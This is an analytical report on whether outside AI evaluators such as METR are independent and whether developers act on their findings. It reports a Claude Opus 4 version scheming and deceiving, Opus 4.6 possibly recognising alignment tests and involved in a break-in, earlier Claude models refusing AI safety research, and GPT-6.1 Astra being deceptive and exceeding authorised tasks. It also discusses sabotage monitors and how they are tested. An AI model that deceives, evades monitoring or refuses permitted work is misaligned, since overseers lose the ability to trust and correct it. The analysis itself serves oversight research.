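METR has disclosed its staff's social ties to AI companies. Gyges thinks these ties would disqualify many of the staff from working as financial auditors. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) adds that one of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small and that people from the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models.

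Both replies are reasonable, but neither removes the risk of cultural capture. There is no public evidence that a developer used these friendships to influence METR, or that METR's findings moved in a developer's favour. METR rejected part of Anthropic's risk report in May and found new weaknesses in both companies' monitoring. But a criticism that someone quietly dropped would leave no trace, so METR should keep people off evaluations that involve their spouses or close friends.

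The charge about money concerns METR's donors, because METR accepts no payment from developers for its evaluations. Gyges points out that $10 million of METR's recent funding came through a programme at RAND, a research organisation. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that the donors always meant the money for METR but admits having no proof.

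Bass (2026) goes much further, claiming that METR is in effect on Anthropic's payroll because its wider network of donors would suffer if Anthropic failed. Bass argues both that METR can't risk hurting Anthropic and that the same network profits from making AI look frightening. A mild report and a harsh one would then each be evidence of capture, so the theory fails the first step of the test. Gyges makes a more careful version of the argument, but identifies a motive without showing that any donor acted on it or that any finding changed.

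Gyges also argues that METR, with about 35 employees and access that Anthropic can revoke, is too weak to check the company. This is the most convincing objection, but as Gyges recognises, it isn't about capture. METR could be completely honest and still miss most of what happens at Anthropic. Capture would be a better description if Anthropic used METR's presence to argue that no regulator was needed, but Amodei has asked for regulation.

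Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing safety groups are too closely tied to the top AI companies, and Curi reports attacks on people at METR over their links to effective altruism. Shared beliefs about AI risk could bias an evaluator, but probably towards alarming reports. Few developers want such reports, so this bias doesn't fit well with the claim that the industry has captured evaluators. A sensible remedy is to add evaluators with other views, as the AI Evaluator Forum recommends. Developers that would rather avoid scrutiny benefit when the public stops trusting evaluators.

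The METR staff member who discussed a job with Anthropic while assessing the company had the most direct conflict of interest. However, METR's findings did not obviously help Anthropic, and METR criticised Anthropic's public wording. The evidence doesn't show that the job talks affected the result, but METR could have avoided the question by taking that person off the project.

Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the results. That would cost little and fit METR's existing habits. When Anthropic planned changes to its risk report in response to METR's criticism, METR published both its original review and the updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see whether METR had softened its judgment.

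## Whether developers act on what evaluators find

Even an honest evaluator working under strong rules achieves little if the developer receives its report and carries on as planned. Since the 1970s, sociologists have studied organisations that behave this way. For AI, the broadest evidence is a November 2026 count of developers' public responses to outside findings. A few cases are also documented in enough detail to trace what a developer changed.

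### Adopting a practice without changing decisions

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not they help with the work. A school or hospital without the usual procedures looks negligent and may lose support. But following them closely can interfere with the work, so the organisation keeps them on paper while its staff do something else. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. It can happen without cynicism, because managers can avoid looking too closely and trust that everyone is acting in good faith.

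James Westphal and Edward Zajac found in 2001 that many American companies announced plans to buy back their own shares, which investors tend to like, and then didn't carry them out. Failing to follow through was more common where chief executives had more power over their boards. That is a bad sign for arrangements in which an AI evaluator's findings go no further than the developer's board.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling in 2012. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a rule but doesn't follow it. In means-ends decoupling, the organisation follows the rule, but the rule does little to achieve its purpose. They expected the second kind to spread as outside scrutiny increased, because it is easier to check whether someone followed a procedure than whether the procedure worked.

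If an AI developer promised outside tests before every launch but skipped them when it was running late, that would be policy-practice decoupling. Journalists could expose it by asking for the missing reports. Means-ends decoupling would be harder to spot, because the developer would commission every test it had promised and publish the results, but send them to a team with no say over the launch. The number of evaluations could rise every year without affecting a single release, so a better sign of influence is whether a developer makes different decisions after bad results than after good ones.

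*Audit Cards* (2025) argues that audits work only if the tests are rigorous and feed into decisions. Developers are often vague about how even their own tests affect their decisions. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for rarely explaining why their results indicate that a model is safe, especially in tests for biological weapons and hacking risks. If a developer never says what result would be too dangerous, no result can contradict its decision to launch.

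Published safety frameworks are supposed to commit developers in advance to acting on what evaluators find. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and didn't make clear who decides. It also urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause.

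### The Belfer Center's count

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on November 18, 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that developers respond to outside findings. They collected reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed them down in stages.

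| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that also met criteria for significant risk, set in advance | 179 |
| Findings with a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 25 |

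The remaining 154 findings, or 86 percent of the 179, had no such response. A response counted only if the company documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly connected it to the finding. A promise to keep improving safety would not qualify. The 154 may therefore include some findings that a company answered vaguely or only in part.

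Using the developers' own frameworks to select findings was sensible because a company can't easily dismiss a finding as trivial if it classifies that kind of danger as serious in its own policy. Setting the criteria for significant risk in advance also made it harder to pick findings that would make the companies look bad. However, someone still had to judge whether each response was proportionate, and experts could disagree about that.

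Casper and colleagues also looked for effects on policy and found documented uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19 percent), but only one case involved binding action. This matters for evaluators such as METR, which now put informing the public first. For most of the period, few governments had the legal power to compel developers to act, which explains part of the result.

### What the count can't show

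Companies may have acted on some of the 86 percent of serious findings that drew no visible response. A company may fix a flaw privately because a public account would help attackers, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator. If companies publicly credited evaluators for half of their fixes, the 25 visible responses would imply about 50 fixes in total, or 28 percent of the 179 findings. If they credited evaluators for a quarter, the share would be 56 percent. Nobody knows how often companies give credit, so the count is compatible with anything from rare responses to nearly universal ones.

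Public records are also patchy. Brundage and colleagues found that reporting on outside audits varies widely between developers and even within one developer, and that system cards often mention outside evaluators without describing their methods in much detail. And companies had at most about three months to respond publicly to the newest findings in the Belfer Center's collection.

Other gaps could make the companies look better than they are. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over publication because they worried about trade secrets. Some agreements also let a developer withdraw partway through an evaluation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that this can keep adverse findings from the public, who may learn only that a review took place. If companies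 are most likely to suppress the findings they don't intend to act on, the published findings will overstate how often they act.

Even when a company credits an evaluator for a fix, the evaluator may not have made a difference. The company's own staff may have already found the flaw, and the fix may not work. Testing the company's next model for the same weakness would be more informative, whether or not the company had said anything about it. Researchers could then compare weaknesses that outsiders had reported with similar ones that nobody had reported. If developers fixed both equally often, the reports probably had little effect.

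Still, the Belfer Center's result seriously weakens the claim that evaluations already hold developers to account. Outsiders usually can't find out what a company did about a dangerous finding. Companies that fix problems can easily show that they did, but they usually haven't done so.

### What Anthropic changed after METR's reviews

The effect of METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports is unusually easy to trace because METR published both its original objections and those that remained after Anthropic responded.

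Anthropic sent METR a draft of its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 on February 11, 2026. METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points and sent its review two weeks later. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR dropped two objections it had rated significant and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had focused on dangerous goals arising from reinforcement learning, although they could also arise at other stages of training. The other was that Anthropic had not explained clearly enough which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. METR would have preferred claims that a test could disprove.

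Most evaluators publish only a final version. If METR had done so, readers wouldn't have known that the review had cleared up eight problems. Counts of published findings will leave out successes like this, because a problem that a developer fixes while the evaluator is drafting may never appear as a finding.

But these changes improved Anthropic's argument more than its safety practices, and METR's main objections remained. METR thought that Opus 4.6 might have recognised some of Anthropic's alignment tests, and that Anthropic had very little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident (METR, 2026).

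It is harder to tell whether Anthropic followed METR's recommendations about practice. In March, METR suggested expanding the monitoring of Claude Code from 10 percent to nearly 100 percent. By August, about half of the text that agents processed reached a monitor at some point, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report it is named after. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that coverage rose fivefold. Coverage probably increased, but Anthropic had its own good reasons to monitor more, especially after the break-ins that summer.

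METR also recommended attacking Anthropic's review processes to find their weaknesses. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published less than four weeks later, describes an exercise of this kind, aimed at the monitoring of training. Three days after that, Anthropic clarified that it had tested only one key component of the system. Anthropic could have started this work before it read METR's advice, so the timing is only weak evidence of influence.

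The connection between findings and action is much clearer for the weaknesses that a METR employee found in Anthropic's internal monitoring. Some were already patched when METR (2026) published the results on March 25. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report, so the company could fix them without giving anything up.

### The survey of sixteen employees

METR's May review examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, which relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Three employees initially said this was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five again, and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

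METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers suggested higher risk, which could have skewed the result, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in this case. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which covered any probability below 50 percent, so the survey would have produced the same result whether every employee put the chance at 45 percent or at 1 percent.

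METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and add the word "modest", which was missing from the report's description of the software improvements. METR therefore removed two objections from its updated review, but it considered the evidence inadequate even with the corrections.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. So Anthropic needed to correct a document, but it didn't have to withdraw or restrict a model that customers were paying for. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, but it let METR publish without removing anything. This is good evidence that the company will accept public criticism of its reasoning, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use.

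METR recommended a bigger survey with more neutral wording and more precise answers. It also suggested tracking how efficient training methods were becoming and how much Anthropic was spending on research. Anthropic later gave METR internal data about its research to use in the November study. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, so outsiders will be able to check whether each one repeats the mistakes METR identified.

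### Responses to other evaluators

OpenAI has publicly credited government testers with several fixes. In the September 2025 announcement that covered the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI also said that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Some reports led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and others to further training of the classifiers that detect misuse. OpenAI described these fixes in groups, so readers can't match each report to a fix.

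A second case involving UK AISI is harder to interpret. Earlier Claude models sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, especially in UK AISI's tests. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better in this respect. METR initially objected that Anthropic hadn't explained why, then withdrew the objection after hearing the explanation privately. The behaviour changed after UK AISI noticed it, but the public can't tell whether its tests prompted the change.

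In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic against using it, even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card. It said that its own staff had seen similar behaviour, which came partly from the early version's extreme willingness to follow harmful instructions, and that it had reduced the problem before release. Anthropic did not release the version Apollo had warned about, but by its own account it already knew about the problem, so it is unclear whether Apollo's warning made the fix more urgent.

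Outside evaluation can also have an effect before the evaluator finds anything. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models, in the summer of 2026, missed some relevant records. Anthropic (2026) says it found these only in August, while gathering material to share with METR. They revealed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic notified those affected and widened its search to about 481 million records. It might not have found the incident then if it hadn't been preparing evidence for METR.

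The clearest recent case of a developer holding back a model is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's October release after internal safety tests. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. The decision shows that safety results can stop a launch even when rivals are moving fast. However, outside evaluators had no publicly known role in it, and there is no known comparable delay that an outside evaluator clearly caused. A company may trust its own staff's findings more than an outsider's, and it can change its own standards without anyone else's agreement.

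### Duties to reply in other industries

AI developers usually don't have to say what they did about an evaluator's findings, but those who receive recommendations from accident investigators often do. Under European Union law, anyone who receives a safety recommendation from air accident investigators, including an aircraft manufacturer, has 90 days to reply. The reply must describe what the recipient has done or is considering, or give reasons for doing nothing. The investigators then have 60 days to say whether they find the reply adequate.

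The American equivalent, the National Transportation Safety Board, can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations. But the Secretary of Transportation must answer those addressed to the department within 90 days and give reasons for refusing any. The board also keeps a public record of every recommendation and whether it considers the response acceptable. By its own count, recipients have adopted about four fifths of its recommendations. That figure isn't directly comparable with the Belfer Center's 14 percent, because the board keeps asking until it can close a case, while researchers had to search for AI developers' responses afterwards. This difference in record-keeping is one reason to copy the board's system.

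Coroners in England and Wales can send a report to any organisation that they believe could help prevent future deaths.

| Procedure | Who must reply | Deadline | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU air accident investigations | Anyone who receives a recommendation | 90 days | Investigators judge the reply within 60 days |
| US transport accident investigations | The Secretary of Transportation | 90 days | The board publicly records whether the response is acceptable |
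| Coroners' reports in England and Wales | The organisation the coroner writes to | 56 days | The reply is normally public, but there is no penalty for silence |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The largest AI developers | 14 days | The evaluator gives an opinion within 7 days |

Researchers have found many coroners' reports with no published reply, so a duty to respond may achieve little unless someone enforces it. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs formal procedures for granting access, responding, making repairs, checking them, and following up.

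*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that evaluators send their full findings, including the confidential parts, to both the developer and an oversight body, which could then hold the developer to any corrective action. The public would get a structured statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations. Including the oversight body would avoid one weakness of today's voluntary agreements, where the developer may be the only party that both knows the full findings and has the power to act on them.

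Anthropic says that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the company's board, has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports since April 29, 2026, and must approve the reviewers. Managers would find it harder to suppress a bad review that the trust had requested. But the trust is part of Anthropic's governance, and outsiders can't see what it does with a review unless someone makes that public.

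Developers and evaluators could set up a simple version of the accident investigators' system without a law. For each recommendation, the evaluator would publish the developer's reply and its own view of whether the reply was adequate. The developer could refuse a recommendation as long as it gave a reason, which is fair because evaluators make mistakes and some fixes aren't worth making. Sensitive details could go to a regulator or a second evaluator.

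A requirement that developers reply to evaluators' recommendations could become a formality, with lawyers giving the same cautious answer to each one. To prevent this, evaluators would need to retest the systems. If a developer says it has fixed a flaw in its monitoring, the evaluator can try the original attack on the updated system, then look for variants that still work.
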